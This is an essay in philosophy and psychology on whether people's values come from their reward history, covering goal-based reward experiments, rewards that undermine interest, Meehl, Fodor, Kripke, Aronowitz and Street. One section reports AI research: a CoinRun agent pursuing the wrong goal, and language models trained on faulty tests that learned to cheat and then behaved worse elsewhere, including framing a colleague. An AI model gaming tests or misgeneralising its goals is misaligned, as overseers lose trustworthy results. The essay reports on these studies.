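Experimenters can now create a reward by giving someone a goal. In McDougle, Ballard and colleagues (2021), *Executive Function Assigns Value to Novel Goal-Congruent Outcomes*, people learned some choices from familiar rewards and others from abstract pictures. The pictures were new to them, and a picture counted as success only because the researchers had just named it as the goal. In the notation of reinforcement learning, the reward for an outcome o when the goal is g is

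r(o, g) = 1 if o = g, and 0 otherwise

The same picture can therefore be worth 1 on one turn and 0 on the next, which no history of reward with the picture itself could explain.

People learned from the pictures, though less well than from points. Brain scans showed reward-like signals in dopamine circuits in both cases. In one part of the striatum, a region involved in learning from reward, the prediction-error signal for goal pictures was not statistically significant, but a direct comparison of the whole brain found no difference between the two conditions.

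The researchers think that executive function, the ability to hold an aim in mind and control attention, gives these pictures their value. When people's prefrontal cortex responded more strongly to the goal, their reward circuits responded more reliably to reaching it. An early version of the work, *Executive modulation of brain reward systems endows goals with value*, also found that people who learned better from goals did better on a separate task. These correlations don't prove that prefrontal activity produced the reward signal.

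Molinaro and Collins, in *Human hacks and bugs in the recruitment of reward systems*, tested learning from goals in more detail. Students had to learn which of three keys went with each of six images. In some blocks, a correct answer earned "+1". In others, each turn began with one picture labelled "Goal" and another labelled "Nongoal", and students saw the goal picture after a correct answer and the nongoal picture after a wrong one. One experiment used new goal and nongoal pictures on every turn, and the other used the same two throughout.

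| Goal pictures | Participants | Correct with points | Correct with goal pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| New on every turn | 90 | 79% | 65% |
| The same throughout | 93 | 79% | 76% |

Guessing would have produced about 33%. Keeping the pictures the same removed most of the difference, which suggests that learning a new goal each time used up working memory, which holds a small amount of information for immediate use. Students pressed a separate key whenever they got the right outcome and rarely made mistakes in doing so, so forgetting which picture was the goal explained little of the difference.

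But a small difference remained even with familiar pictures, and students said that points felt more rewarding. Points probably had an advantage because students had been collecting them in games and at school for years. *When 0 is good* put this history in conflict with the goal by telling people to aim for "+0" instead of "+1". They managed it, so a current goal can apparently override what past rewards have taught, but they learned more slowly.

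### From a goal to a habit of judging

A goal that someone must keep in mind all day is a poor model of a value. In *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning* (2026, first released in 2025), Molinaro and Collins suggest how a goal might become more permanent. At first a person compares each outcome with the goal in working memory. If her goals have something in common, she replaces them with a simpler rule, such as "purple pictures are good", and stores it in long-term memory. She can then judge outcomes automatically. They compare this to a chess beginner who first aims for particular winning positions, then learns to control the centre, and eventually does so without thinking.

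In the first experiment, 54 people learned less well as the number of goal pictures in a block rose from one to four, although only one goal mattered at a time. They may have been trying to find one rule for all the goals, or they may just have been mixing up the pictures.

The second experiment, with 51 people, fixed the number of pictures at eight, all simple figures that differed in shape, colour and whether they were filled in. In some blocks one feature identified every goal (for example, all the goals were filled in). In other blocks people needed all three features to tell goals from nongoals. They chose the right key more often when one feature was enough (d = 0.54), and the researchers estimated the difference at 3 to 13 percentage points. Each goal appeared equally often in both kinds of block, so repetition alone doesn't explain the difference.

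This is close to Sotala's idea that people value concepts, because a single feature came to stand for a set of successful outcomes. But in his account, rewards come first and the person forms a concept from them, whereas here an instruction made the outcomes rewarding and the concept only made them easier to recognise. The researchers also did not test whether anyone still liked filled-in figures after the goal had ended, and it seems unlikely that many did.

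### Rewards that make people care less

If rewards create values, rewarding children for drawing should make them value it more. Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett tested this in 1973, in *Undermining Children's Intrinsic Interest with Extrinsic Reward*, with nursery-school children who already liked drawing with felt-tip pens. They promised some of the children a certificate with a gold star and a ribbon for drawing. Others received the same certificate as a surprise, and the rest received nothing. A week or two later, the researchers put the pens out during free play and offered no reward:

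| Earlier award | Share of free play spent drawing |
|---|---|
| Promised | 8.6% |
| Surprise | 18.1% |
| None | 16.7% |

The simple learning rule can't explain the first figure. Suppose drawing is worth 3 to a child and the certificate adds 7, so her estimate for drawing rises towards 10. When the certificates stop, her estimate falls back towards 3, but never below it. She should end up at least as keen as a child who never got a certificate, but the children who had been promised one drew about half as much. Something must have made drawing itself less rewarding to them, or made them see it differently.

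The researchers proposed that these children came to see drawing as something they did for the certificate. A surprise certificate could not have this effect, because the children had finished drawing before they heard about it. On this view, how much a reward adds to a value depends on what the person takes the reward to mean.

Kou Murayama and colleagues found a related change in the brain in 2010. They asked 28 people to stop a stopwatch as close as possible to five seconds, a game people tend to enjoy, and paid half of them for each success. In a second, unpaid round, success produced a weaker response than before in the striatum of those who had earned money, but not in the others. The study was small, but it suggests that the brain's reward for success can fall after payment.

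Edward Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan combined 128 experiments of this kind in 1999. They measured interest mainly by whether people chose to continue the activity once the rewards had ended. An effect of −0.40 means that the rewarded group was 0.4 standard deviations lower:

| Reward | Effect on free choice (d) |
|---|---|
| For taking part | −0.40 |
| For finishing the task | −0.36 |
| For doing it well | −0.28 |
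| Praise and other positive feedback | +0.33 |

Judy Cameron and David Pierce had reached a milder conclusion in 1994 after combining 96 experiments. They found that rewards did not generally reduce interest, except for promised, tangible rewards that people got just for doing a task. Deci and colleagues replied that this analysis had mixed dull tasks with interesting ones, and people can't lose an interest they never had. When Cameron, Pierce and Katherine Banko separated the two in 2001, they found that rewards increased interest in dull tasks. On interesting tasks, promised rewards reduced interest if they were only loosely tied to performance. The two sides still disagreed about how much this should worry schools and employers, but by then both accepted that some rewards can weaken an existing interest.

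The result for praise is the most relevant to the girl and her toys, and it supports Sotala's account, though Deci and colleagues found that praise helped children less than college students. Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello reported in 2008 that 20-month-olds who had received a toy for helping an adult later helped less than those who had received nothing, while praise did not reduce later helping. The girl's parents were probably wise to praise her rather than give her sweets. But infants who help without any reward seem to care about helping already, and a reward-based account must also explain that.

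Sotala could say that a promised certificate attaches affect to the wrong concept, so that the child comes to like certificates more than drawing. This would explain why her interest in drawing doesn't grow, but not why it falls. He could add that being made to work for a prize is slightly unpleasant, and that this feeling spreads to drawing. That is possible, but he would need evidence that the children disliked the promise at the time.

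### Does the claim say anything?

If a reward is defined as whatever makes people value things, then "people value what has rewarded them" is true by definition and explains nothing. Psychologists argued over the same problem in Edward Thorndike's law of effect, according to which animals repeat actions that have satisfying results. Thorndike called a result satisfying if the animal did nothing to avoid it and often acted to get it. His critics suspected that the law was circular because it explained what animals do by what they do.

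Paul Meehl's *On the Circularity of the Law of Effect* (1950) answers with a story about a Martian who knows nothing of pleasure or reward. The Martian watches a rat gradually learn to turn right in a T-shaped maze. Turning right twists the rat's body, takes it to a box with knots in the wood, and brings it closer to a green wall, the North Pole, a dynamo across the campus, and a cup of sunflower seeds. The Martian changes these one at a time and finds that only the seeds affect the learning. He then finds that a hungry rat will also learn to pull chains, press levers and roll marbles for sunflower seeds.

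The first experiment identifies the seeds as a reinforcer, meaning something that strengthens the behaviour it follows. The prediction that they will also strengthen other behaviour could have turned out false, so it isn't true by definition. Meehl states two general laws:

- **The weak law:** anything that reinforces one learnable response will reinforce all of that animal's learnable responses.
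- **The strong law:** an animal never learns to do something more without a reinforcer of this kind.

"Learnable" allows for exceptions. A very hungry cat, for instance, probably can't learn to carry fresh liver across a room and put it in a box, because it will eat the liver first. Meehl leaves open whether either law is true, and calls the strong one a "rash inductive leap".

The same check works for praise. If a mother's praise also makes her daughter tidy up more often, it is a reward for this child regardless of her values. Researchers can then ask whether praising the girl for sharing makes her care about sharing. Sotala's definition goes further than the claim that rewards can produce values, and it is much riskier because it resembles the strong law.

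The goal pictures don't fit Meehl's weak law neatly. A picture that strengthens a key press on one turn may do nothing on the next, when another picture is the goal. But Meehl's laws already include the animal's condition, since seeds reinforce a rat only if it is hungry. One could treat having a goal as a condition like hunger, and predict that a goal picture will reinforce any learnable response while it is the goal. The law would then be testable again, but it would explain the reward by what the person is trying to achieve, which is Butler's order of explanation.

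### Did the goals come from earlier rewards?

The best defense of a reward-based account is that this order holds for only one step. The students wanted to reach the goal pictures because they wanted to do well in the experiment. They may have wanted that because teachers had praised them for following instructions, and the word "Goal" may have become a conditioned reinforcer. The praise had pleased them because they wanted approval, and they wanted approval because warm voices and smiles had comforted them as babies. The explanation can stop there, because a baby can enjoy a warm voice without first wanting one, just as an adult can enjoy a cool breeze.

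On this reply, values and rewards produce each other in turn, starting with an inborn reward. *Goal-Driven Cognition in the Brain* (2014) proposes something similar over a shorter period. People weigh a goal's costs and benefits carefully while choosing it, but once they commit, they mainly value progress towards it. Past rewards could therefore help explain why someone took up a goal, while the goal explains why certain things reward her afterwards.

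Some evidence suggests that rewards affect goals as well as actions. In *Reward Reinforcement Creates Enduring Facilitation of Goal-directed Behavior*, Ballard, Waskom and colleagues (2024) had 86 people judge moving shapes by one of three rules (colour, form or direction), depending on a cue. Correct answers under one rule earned money 85% of the time, compared with 15% for the other two. After a six-minute break, participants completed a final phase that they knew paid nothing. They were still more accurate under the rule that had paid well (odds ratio 1.15) and about 1.7% faster. Because the rule required different key presses for different shapes, the money had strengthened more than a single movement.

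But the cue told participants which rule to follow, so the experiment tested how well they carried out a goal rather than whether they had come to want it. The benefit was small, and the researchers measured it within the same session. The researchers also expected participants to find it harder to switch away from the highly rewarded rule, as they would from a habit, but found no reliable sign of this.

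A defender of the reward account can always suppose that some forgotten reward produced a goal. Meehl sees no harm in such suppositions as long as other evidence could confirm them. Calling something a conditioned reinforcer, for example, implies an earlier pairing that researchers could look for. To explain the woman's concern about fairness this way, they would have to find out what rewarded her as a small child, then show that she began to care about approval after those rewards, and about fairness after approval. Her own memories would be poor evidence, because people easily invent a history for the values they have now.

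An experiment could test one step of the series. Two instructors would each work with the same group of children for several weeks. Following the first instructor's suggestions would regularly lead to praise and enjoyable games, while following the second's would lead to the same games no more often than ignoring them. Each instructor would then name a new picture as the goal of a task, with no prize and nobody watching. If goals get their value from earlier rewards, the children should learn better from the first instructor's picture and try harder to get it. The researchers would have to check that the children understood and remembered both goals equally well, since they might learn better from the first instructor's picture only because they paid that instructor more attention. If they understood both goals equally well and still cared about them equally, a defender of the reward account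 would have to find a source for the pictures' value other than the rewards for following instructions.

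## Can past rewards settle which concept is valued?

If researchers traced the woman's concern for fairness to her parents' praise, that would explain why she came to care about something, but perhaps not why she came to care about fairness in particular, because the praise fits other concepts too.

Say that when she was four, her parents praised her ten times for helping a friend. On every occasion she helped a friend, pleased an adult, and had somebody watching. "Helping friends", "pleasing adults" and "being seen to help" therefore fit all ten occasions equally well. On the eleventh, they can lead to different choices:

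| Eleventh occasion | If she values helping friends | If she values pleasing adults | If she values being seen to help |
|---|---|---|---|
| She finds her friend's lost glove and could slip it into his bag unseen | She returns it | She has no reason to | She has no reason to |
| Her friend is stuck in his coat, but her mother wants her at lunch | She stays to help | She goes to lunch | She stays if people are watching |
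| A child she dislikes falls over in front of other children | She has no reason to help | She has no reason to help | She helps |

Aronowitz points out that something besides the reward has to connect the reward to the thing valued. Being present when the reward arrives is not enough, because all three candidates were present every time.

The learning equation leaves the same gap. Suppose the girl's estimate is the sum of three weights, one for each concept, all starting at 0. Each time she receives praise worth 10, every weight changes by its own learning rate times the prediction error. If all three rates are 0.1, the total after ten occasions is about 9.7, and each weight is about 3.2. If she notices adults' reactions more, and the rate for "pleasing adults" is therefore 0.2, the total is about 9.9, with 5.0 for pleasing adults and 2.5 for each of the others. The rewards push the total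 towards 10 in both cases, but how the total is divided among the concepts depends on what she notices.

An observer who infers a reward function from behaviour has a similar problem. Here, though, the gap remains even when every reward is known.

### Dogs, foxes and quaddition

This problem also arises in philosophical theories of how thoughts come to be about things. On a causal theory, a mental symbol means dog because dogs cause it, but a fox in poor light may cause it too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* explains this difficulty, which Jerry Fodor called the disjunction problem. Someone who applies the symbol to the fox has made a mistake if it means dog, but not if it means dog-or-fox. A causal theory must explain why the first reading is correct.

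Fred Dretske's solution resembles a reward-based account. A teacher trains a learner to apply a symbol to dogs, and the training fixes the symbol's meaning. Fodor objected that if a fox had turned up just before the training ended, the learner would have applied the symbol to it too, so she may have learned dog-or-fox. Dretske can't reply that the teacher meant her to learn dog, because he wanted to explain meaning without assuming anything that already has meaning, as the teacher's intentions do.

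Sotala could appeal to the parents' intentions, since he isn't trying to explain where all meaning comes from, but those intentions don't determine what a child learns. For example, parents who want a kind child sometimes raise one who is kind only when other people are watching.

The problem also applies to each link in a chain of causes. A dog causes an image on the retina, which then causes the symbol, so perhaps the symbol means the image. Likewise, the friend's relief makes the mother smile and say "well done", and her words set off a response in the girl's brain. If this happened on all ten occasions, those occasions are consistent with the girl valuing any link in the chain.

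Fodor's own solution was that foxes cause the symbol only because dogs do, while dogs would cause it even if foxes didn't. A similar test might work for values. By that test, the girl values helping friends if losing interest in helping them would also end her interest in being seen to help, but not the reverse. The test is sensible, but it concerns only how her motives depend on each other now, since Fodor required the dependence to hold at a single time. She could therefore pass it whatever her history of rewards.

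Saul Kripke raised a more radical problem in 1982, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets out. Suppose someone who has only added numbers below 57 works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant "quus", which gives the same results as addition for numbers below 57 and otherwise gives 5. Her earlier sums all fit both meanings, so perhaps she should answer 5.

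Appealing to a rule she learned doesn't answer Kripke's sceptic, because he can reinterpret the words of the rule. Nor does appealing to her disposition to give the sum, because some numbers are too large for her to have any disposition to add them, and the sceptic can make the two functions differ only there. The simplicity of addition gives an observer a reason to believe that she meant addition, but the sceptic is asking what made it true. The girl's mother would have the same trouble if she explained, "We're pleased because you helped," since the explanation works only if the girl already understands "helped" as her mother does.

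If the sceptic is right, every theory that mentions concepts is in difficulty, so it would be unfair to hold this against Sotala in particular. Nobody seriously believes that people mean quus, but some people do help only when others are watching, and a psychologist would want to know whether the girl is one of them. The ten occasions on which she was praised don't settle this. This problem is much milder than the sceptic's, but it does count against defining her values by her rewards.

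### Similarity from somewhere else

Sotala's concepts group situations by where they lead as well as by how much reward they offer, so a dinner and a compliment that are equally rewarding fall under different concepts. But the girl's three concepts cover the same ten occasions, with the same steps before and after, so neither criterion can distinguish them. Something other than the rewards must make one grouping more natural to her.

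Aronowitz has an account of where such groupings come from, and argues that they are part of what a person values. Masha, who cooked dinner for her sister, grew up in a religious Jewish household and later became an atheist. She no longer thinks or feels that it matters whether she keeps meat and dairy apart. Yet she still asks herself "meat or dairy?" when she plans lunch, and she still plans her days as ending at sunset. If she asked "spicy or not?" instead, she might eat something else. Aronowitz concludes that Masha still values some of her former religious life.

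The argument rests on two claims about state spaces, the ways people divide up situations and options. The first, which Aronowitz calls informational divergence, is that a person's state space contains information about her values that nobody could work out from the rewards she currently responds to. The second, causal divergence, is that this information has intelligible sources, such as her past or her culture, and is not just noise.

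Part of the evidence comes from research on where people think one event ends and another begins. French speakers tend to use a new verb when a moving person changes direction (Anna comes in, then *goes up* the stairs), while in German one verb can cover both movements. Gerwien and von Stutterheim (2018), whose study Aronowitz cites, asked both groups to watch videos and press a key whenever a new event began. The French speakers were more likely to press it when someone changed direction, and the German speakers did not mark these changes. Other boundaries seem to be shared by everyone, such as going from indoors to outdoors, and some depend on the individual, such as a moment that person found surprising.

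Someone could accept both divergences and still hold that state spaces merely reflect values. Aronowitz thinks this "mere reflection" view is correct for some machines. Suppose a designer wants a robot to escape from hedge mazes and has to choose how it will represent them. The value of a representation c is

VOR(c) = U(π_c) − C(c)

where U(π_c) is the expected utility of the best plan the robot can make with c, and C(c) is the cost of the computation. If a detailed three-dimensional model allows plans worth 10 but costs 4, while a flat grid allows plans worth 9 and costs 1, the grid wins by 8 to 6. A robot that trims hedges would need to represent their height, and one that clears the paths would need to represent the weight of obstacles. Anyone who saw only the three representations could guess which robot had which job. But the designer derived each representation from the job, so it adds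 nothing to what the robot values.

Masha's case is different because her current rewards conflict with her state space, the way she divides up food. Aronowitz also gives a reason why people would keep an old state space after their values change. Revising it each time would take a lot of effort, because they would have to translate all their old knowledge into the new categories, and that effort would be wasted if they changed their minds again. Aronowitz therefore defends "partial constitution", the view that state spaces and rewards are both part of what valuing is.

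Another of Aronowitz's characters, Hamza, always picks whichever option he thinks is best for birds. When he buys windows, he considers only whether to get single or double panes, although he knows that a visible coating protects birds much better. On a pure reward theory, Hamza cares about birds wholeheartedly but plans badly. If he keeps failing to draw the distinctions that matter to birds, Aronowitz would call him ambivalent. That seems right if he never thinks of birds until he sees an option that involves them, but less so if he was in a hurry when he bought the windows.

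Aronowitz found no study that tested whether past values survive in present state spaces. The claim that they do is an inference from two findings about memory: people store the boundaries between events, and stored memories are often slow to change. The French and German study suggests that language affects how people divide events, but not that French speakers care more about changes of direction, so it doesn't supply the missing evidence.

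A cook who has worked for years in a kosher restaurant, without ever being religious, might also ask "meat or dairy?" when planning lunch at home. It seems odd to say that the cook partly values religious observance. Aronowitz might accept that the cook does, having discussed a man named Zaid who picks up his bird-loving brother's way of dividing up the world and so acquires some reason to care about birds. But Aronowitz is unsure whether readers will find the verdict about Zaid intuitive. Masha's question is good evidence of what she used to value, but whether she still values it is a matter of interpretation.

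Even so, Aronowitz points out that the praise doesn't reflect which question the girl asks herself when a friend is in trouble. She may ask "What does he need?" or "Is Mum watching?" Either question would have led her to help on all ten occasions, but the one she asks is better evidence of her values than the praise is.

### The agent that ran past the coin

Computer scientists can create this ambiguity deliberately and see what a learner does. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts on the left, avoids obstacles and enemies, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same rewards. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still avoided the obstacles, but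 it ran to the right-hand end and generally ignored the coin. They call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in new surroundings but pursues something other than what it was rewarded for.

The agent's score can hide which goal it learned. In a later version of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), a trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, while a program that only moved and jumped to the right got it in 55.50%.

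Varying the training helps a great deal. Langosco and colleagues found that agents pursued the coin much more reliably if just 2% of the training levels had it in a random place. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that scattering the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. But evidence that distinguishes two goals does not always make a learner drop the wrong one. In a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese near the upper right corner, agents kept heading for the corner until the researchers spread the cheese over quite a large area.

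When past rewards fit more than one concept equally well, the learner's own tendencies determine which one it values. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to find a yellow line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. Its rewards had not favoured colour over shape, but it chose the gem 89% of the time.

The CoinRun agent even had two different goals, one in its critic, which estimated the value function, and one in its actor, which chose the moves. The critic gave its highest estimates to positions beside the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was visible. When the researchers made that wall passable, the actor ran through it all 114 times, away from the place the critic rated highest. This is awkward for Sotala, who looks for values in the stored value function, because the same history of rewards had produced a different goal in the agent's behaviour.

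### The same rewards in a different frame

Unlike a child, the CoinRun agent had no concepts before its training. Language models are closer to a child in this respect, since they learn from a large amount of text before anyone trains them with rewards. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained a model on 103 programming problems with faulty tests, which it could pass by cheating, for example by ending the program before the tests ran. By the end of training, the model cheated nearly every time. It also behaved worse in unrelated scenarios, including one in which it could frame a human colleague for misconduct.

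In other runs, the researchers added an instruction that cheating was acceptable in this case. The model still learned to cheat, but in the unrelated scenarios it behaved about as well as models that had never learned to cheat. The reward and the rewarded behaviour were the same, so the instruction seems to have changed what else the model learned. Similarly, children's interest in drawing fell after they received a promised certificate but not after a surprise one.

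Jose and Stastny then trained the model, before the reward training, on about 56,000 documents that presented this kind of cheating as compatible with good behaviour. The model described cheating favourably, even when challenged. But after reward training, it behaved worse than models that had not seen the documents. Its runs scored 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other models (higher is worse; p = 0.008). When documents instead linked cheating to a new trait, a tendency to judge actions by their consequences, the same kind of reward training made the model's moral answers more focused on consequences, as intended. The researchers suggest that the documents could create a new association but not override an old one, though they tested only one model and one set of problems.

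This case is like the girl's, except that the prior associations are visible. What a reward teaches depends on what the learner already connects with the rewarded act, and the learner's opinions about the act can be a poor guide to those connections.

Other studies find that framing works, but not dependably. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) trained models on examples of cheating instead of rewarding them for it. Models instructed to cheat during this training cheated less once the instructions were removed, and unrelated instructions worked much worse. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two models cheated nearly every time with such an instruction and almost never without it. But *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports that models trained with rewards under this kind of instruction still cheated 23% to 45% of the time, depending on the later prompt. Jose and Stastny mention another team that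 found no measurable benefit. According to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026), Riché and Warncke attribute part of the effect to having a fixed prompt during training, whatever it says. The effects of preparing a model with documents may also wear off. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, the effects of documents about misaligned AI tended to disappear after the model was later trained in reasoning.

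### What is left for reward history to define?

A defender of Sotala can reply that children already find some things more alike than others. This sense of similarity is partly inborn and partly learned from the language and customs around them. No child concludes that her parents are praising her for following the rule "help friends until you turn seven, then hinder them", although the ten occasions fit that rule too.

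The reply rules out the strange candidates, but the girl's three candidates are all ordinary concepts that a child could easily form. Further rewards might separate them, as moving the coin did in CoinRun. Praise, however, always comes from somebody who is pleased and has found out what she did, so no amount of parental praise could separate helping friends from pleasing adults, or from helping when somebody will find out.

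Other rewards could settle which concept she values. Her friend's relief might please her even while her mother frowned about lunch. With the glove, nobody thanks her, and her only reward is the pleasure of thinking about him finding it. That pleasure could be one of the rewards that formed her value if it comes from an inborn sympathy, but not if she feels it only because she already cares about helping him.

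Two girls could be praised on exactly the same ten occasions and still come to value different things. One might mostly notice her friend's face and come to value helping friends, while the other might mostly notice her mother's and come to value pleasing adults. Reward history alone therefore does not determine what a person values.

Sotala's definition can accommodate both girls, since each values a concept that abstracts over rewarded situations. But then reward history only limits which concepts can be values. The definition would still require a link to past rewards, but what each girl now values for its own sake would determine which of the possible concepts is her value.

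There may not yet be an answer to which concept a four-year-old values. While helping friends, pleasing adults and being seen to help all happen together, she may value them as one thing. The woman at the office has been in situations where acting fairly doesn't bring approval, such as when her objection to the promotion annoys her manager and wins her no admiration. Her anger in such situations is better evidence that she values fairness than anything her parents once praised.

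## Does the origin of a value show whether to hold it?

Suppose researchers traced the woman's concern for fairness to her parents' praise. She might be alarmed, because she could have learned the opposite if they had praised her for grabbing toys. Or she might not mind, since she had to learn fairness somewhere. Which reaction is right depends on whether the cause of a value can count for or against holding it.

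### From "is" to "ought"

David Hume complained in 1740 that writers on morality move from claims about what is the case to claims about what ought to be without explaining the step. The argument "My parents rewarded me for sharing, so I ought to share" has this gap. It needs a further premise, such as "people ought to do whatever their parents rewarded", which few people would accept after thinking about children whose parents reward cruelty. The argument "I care about fairness only because of my parents' praise, so fairness isn't worth caring about" also lacks a premise, so as it stands it doesn't show that anyone should stop caring about fairness.

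G. E. Moore turned a similar thought into an argument about definitions in *Principia Ethica* (1903):

1. If "good" meant the same as some natural description, such as "what people have been rewarded for", nobody who understood the words could sensibly ask whether things of that description are good. Nobody who knows what "bachelor" means wonders whether bachelors are unmarried.
2. For any such description, people can sensibly ask this. "I was rewarded for this, but is it good?" is a real question.
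3. Therefore "good" does not mean the same as any natural description.

Moore also concluded that goodness is not a natural property, and most critics attack this step. Two expressions can differ in meaning and still refer to the same thing, as "water" and "H₂O" do. A theory could likewise identify goodness with a natural property even if the identity sounds doubtful to everyone.

Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons replied in the early 1990s that "good" doesn't refer to things the way "water" does. They imagined a planet whose people use "good" to decide what to do, as people on Earth do, but apply it to things with different natural properties. The two peoples seem to disagree about what is good, but they couldn't if the word referred to whatever guides its use, because they would be talking about different things. Similarly, suppose one woman was praised as a child for sharing and another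 for grabbing. When they argue about whether sharing is good, they contradict each other, which they would not do if each meant "what my own rewards taught me to value".

Sotala avoids most of this because he defines what people value, and a person can value something bad. A version of Moore's question still applies to his definition, though, since "I was rewarded for this, and I enjoy it, but do I really value it?" also sounds like a real question.

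### Desires that people disown

Sotala takes his example of the addict who does not want to want the drug from a 1971 paper by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. Frankfurt's unwilling addict wants both to take the drug and to abstain, and he wants the desire to abstain to be the one that moves him. When he takes the drug anyway, he feels that the craving has moved him against his will. Frankfurt compares him with an addict who has the same craving but doesn't care which of his desires he acts on. The two men may differ in this way even if their cravings are equally strong and their past rewards were the same.

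Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a desire about desires is still only a desire. A person might be as indifferent to it as Frankfurt's second addict is to his cravings, so its higher level doesn't explain why it should count as what the person really wants. Frankfurt had said that a decisive commitment settles the matter at every level. Watson argued that if commitment settles it, a person could commit herself directly to a course of action, and the levels would be unnecessary.

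Watson distinguished desiring from valuing. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his racket into his opponent's face without seeing any value in doing so. On Watson's view, a person's values are the ends she would name, when calm and honest with herself, as part of a good and defensible life. He later doubted this view because people sometimes wholeheartedly pursue things they don't judge best.

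Two desires can have almost the same reward history even if only one of them is a value. Suppose the girl's parents praised her ten times for sharing, and her classmates laughed ten times when she mimicked a boy's stammer. She enjoyed the laughter as much as the praise. As an adult, she still enjoys fair dealing and cruel jokes, but she is ashamed of the jokes. We cannot identify fairness as the value by counting rewards. Nor can we do so by favoring liking over wanting, as Sotala does, because the woman likes both.

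Sotala's partial answer for the addict, bad feelings about being a drug user, would fit her too, since she could feel bad about being someone who mocks people. But he admits that this answer leaves inner conflict partly unexplained, and it also doesn't show which side of the conflict is the person's own. In *Human Values ≠ Goodness* (2025), the AI researcher John Wentworth describes gay men who grew up hearing that attraction to men is wrong. They are still attracted to men, but the attraction may now also set off shame. Sotala's answer doesn't distinguish such a man from the addict, since each wants something and feels bad about being a person who wants it. Yet many people would say that the addict's bad feeling reflects his values and that the gay man's shame does not.

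Watson's test gives the right answer if the man rejects the shame when he is calm. But he may sincerely accept the shame for twenty years, then conclude that he had been wrong about what he valued. If he is right, people can be mistaken about their own values even after careful thought.

### Can a cause discredit a value?

Richard Joyce imagines a pill that makes people believe Napoleon won the Battle of Waterloo. Someone who discovers that he took the pill, and has no other evidence about the battle, should stop trusting his belief. The discovery shows that he had no good reason for the belief, but not that Napoleon lost. Philosophers call an argument that challenges a belief by pointing to its origin a debunking argument.

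Sharon Street gave the best-known debunking argument about value in 2006. It is aimed at realism, the view that some things are valuable whatever anyone thinks or feels about them:

1. Natural selection has strongly influenced what people value. Nearly everyone thinks they have reason to look after their children, for example, and ancestors who cared for their children tended to leave more descendants.
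2. If realism is true, selection either had nothing to do with the truth about value or favoured ancestors who could grasp that truth.
3. If it had nothing to do with the truth, it would be an extraordinary coincidence for human values to be mostly right.
4. The suggestion that selection favoured a grasp of the truth is poor science. Caring for children helps them survive whether or not it is truly valuable, so the truth adds nothing to the explanation.
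5. A realist must therefore accept either that human values are probably far from the truth or a poor scientific explanation.

Street rejects realism without rejecting the values themselves. If what is valuable depends on people's attitudes, the match between the two is not a coincidence that needs explaining, and parents can still think they should look after their children.

Reward history seems to supply a second argument of this kind. Let T be the claim that sharing is good, and B the fact that the girl grew up believing it. Her belief supports T only to the extent that this ratio is above 1:

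P(B | T) / P(B | not T)

If her parents would have praised sharing whether or not it was good, the probability that she believes in sharing might be 0.9 in both cases. The ratio of the two probabilities is then 1, so her belief is no evidence that sharing is good.

But parents, unlike natural selection, can have reasons for what they reward. A pupil may believe that 7 × 8 is 56 because a teacher praised her for saying so, and this doesn't discredit the belief, because the teacher knows arithmetic. If the girl's parents were decent judges of conduct, the probability that she would believe sharing is good might be 0.9 if it is good and 0.3 if it isn't, so her belief would triple the odds that it is. A critic will then ask where the parents got their judgment. It traces back through their own upbringing to their ancestors' inborn reward functions, which natural selection shaped. Each generation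 therefore mostly inherits Street's problem, and reward history adds little that is independent of it. Reward history may matter more when people disagree. If two sisters-in-law find that their upbringings entirely explain their quarrel about loyalty, and neither can offer any other support for her view, both have a reason to be less confident.

Using the ratio also assumes that sharing might not have been good. Many realists think that basic moral truths could not have been different, just as 7 × 8 could not have been 57, so they may doubt that the lower probability has any clear meaning.

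In 2010, David Enoch replied on behalf of realism, granting that selection never detected the truth about value. He supposed that survival is at least somewhat good. Selection led people to value what promotes survival, so many of their values would then be roughly correct without any coincidence. Knut Skarsaune made a similar reply using pleasure and pain, which suits a reward-based account even better. If pleasure is usually good, people who learn to value what they have enjoyed will often value good things.

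Both replies assume that something is good, and Street's supporters object that this is the kind of belief in question. Realists answer that nobody can show that eyesight is reliable without trusting some perception, so it is unfair to demand a defence of values that assumes no values. This is a reasonable answer to a doubt about all values at once, but less helpful for doubts about particular values. The laughter at the boy's stammer was pleasant too, and the woman's objection to favouritism makes her own life less pleasant.

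### Responses without the history

Some theories define what is valuable by human responses without giving past rewards a special role. David Lewis proposed in 1989 that something is a value if people would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. He took valuing something to mean desiring to desire it, partly because an addict can crave a drug without wanting to crave it. Conditions are ideal when people imagine as fully as possible what the thing is like. The woman would have to imagine in detail working where promotions depend on merit and working where they depend on favours, including favours to herself. If she and others like her would then want to want fairness, it is a value.

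Praise may have helped to produce a person's disposition to value something, but on Lewis's theory the disposition would count equally if the person had been born with it. However, people with different upbringings might respond differently even if they imagined everything perfectly. Lewis accepted that something may be a value for one population but not for another. He also worried that seasickness would have been a value if people had been disposed to value it. He thought that counting only people's actual dispositions would make this worry harder to express but would not remove it.

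Fitting-attitude theories add a standard that people's responses can fail to meet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitting Attitude Theories of Value* explains the difference with humour. On a simple dispositional theory, a joke is funny if it amuses normal people in standard conditions. On a fitting-attitude theory, it is funny if amusement is a fitting response, and even normal people can laugh at the wrong things. Calling a joke funny then means endorsing laughter at it, not predicting that people will laugh. The classmates' laughter shows that the girl's mimicry amused them, but not that amusement was a fitting response.

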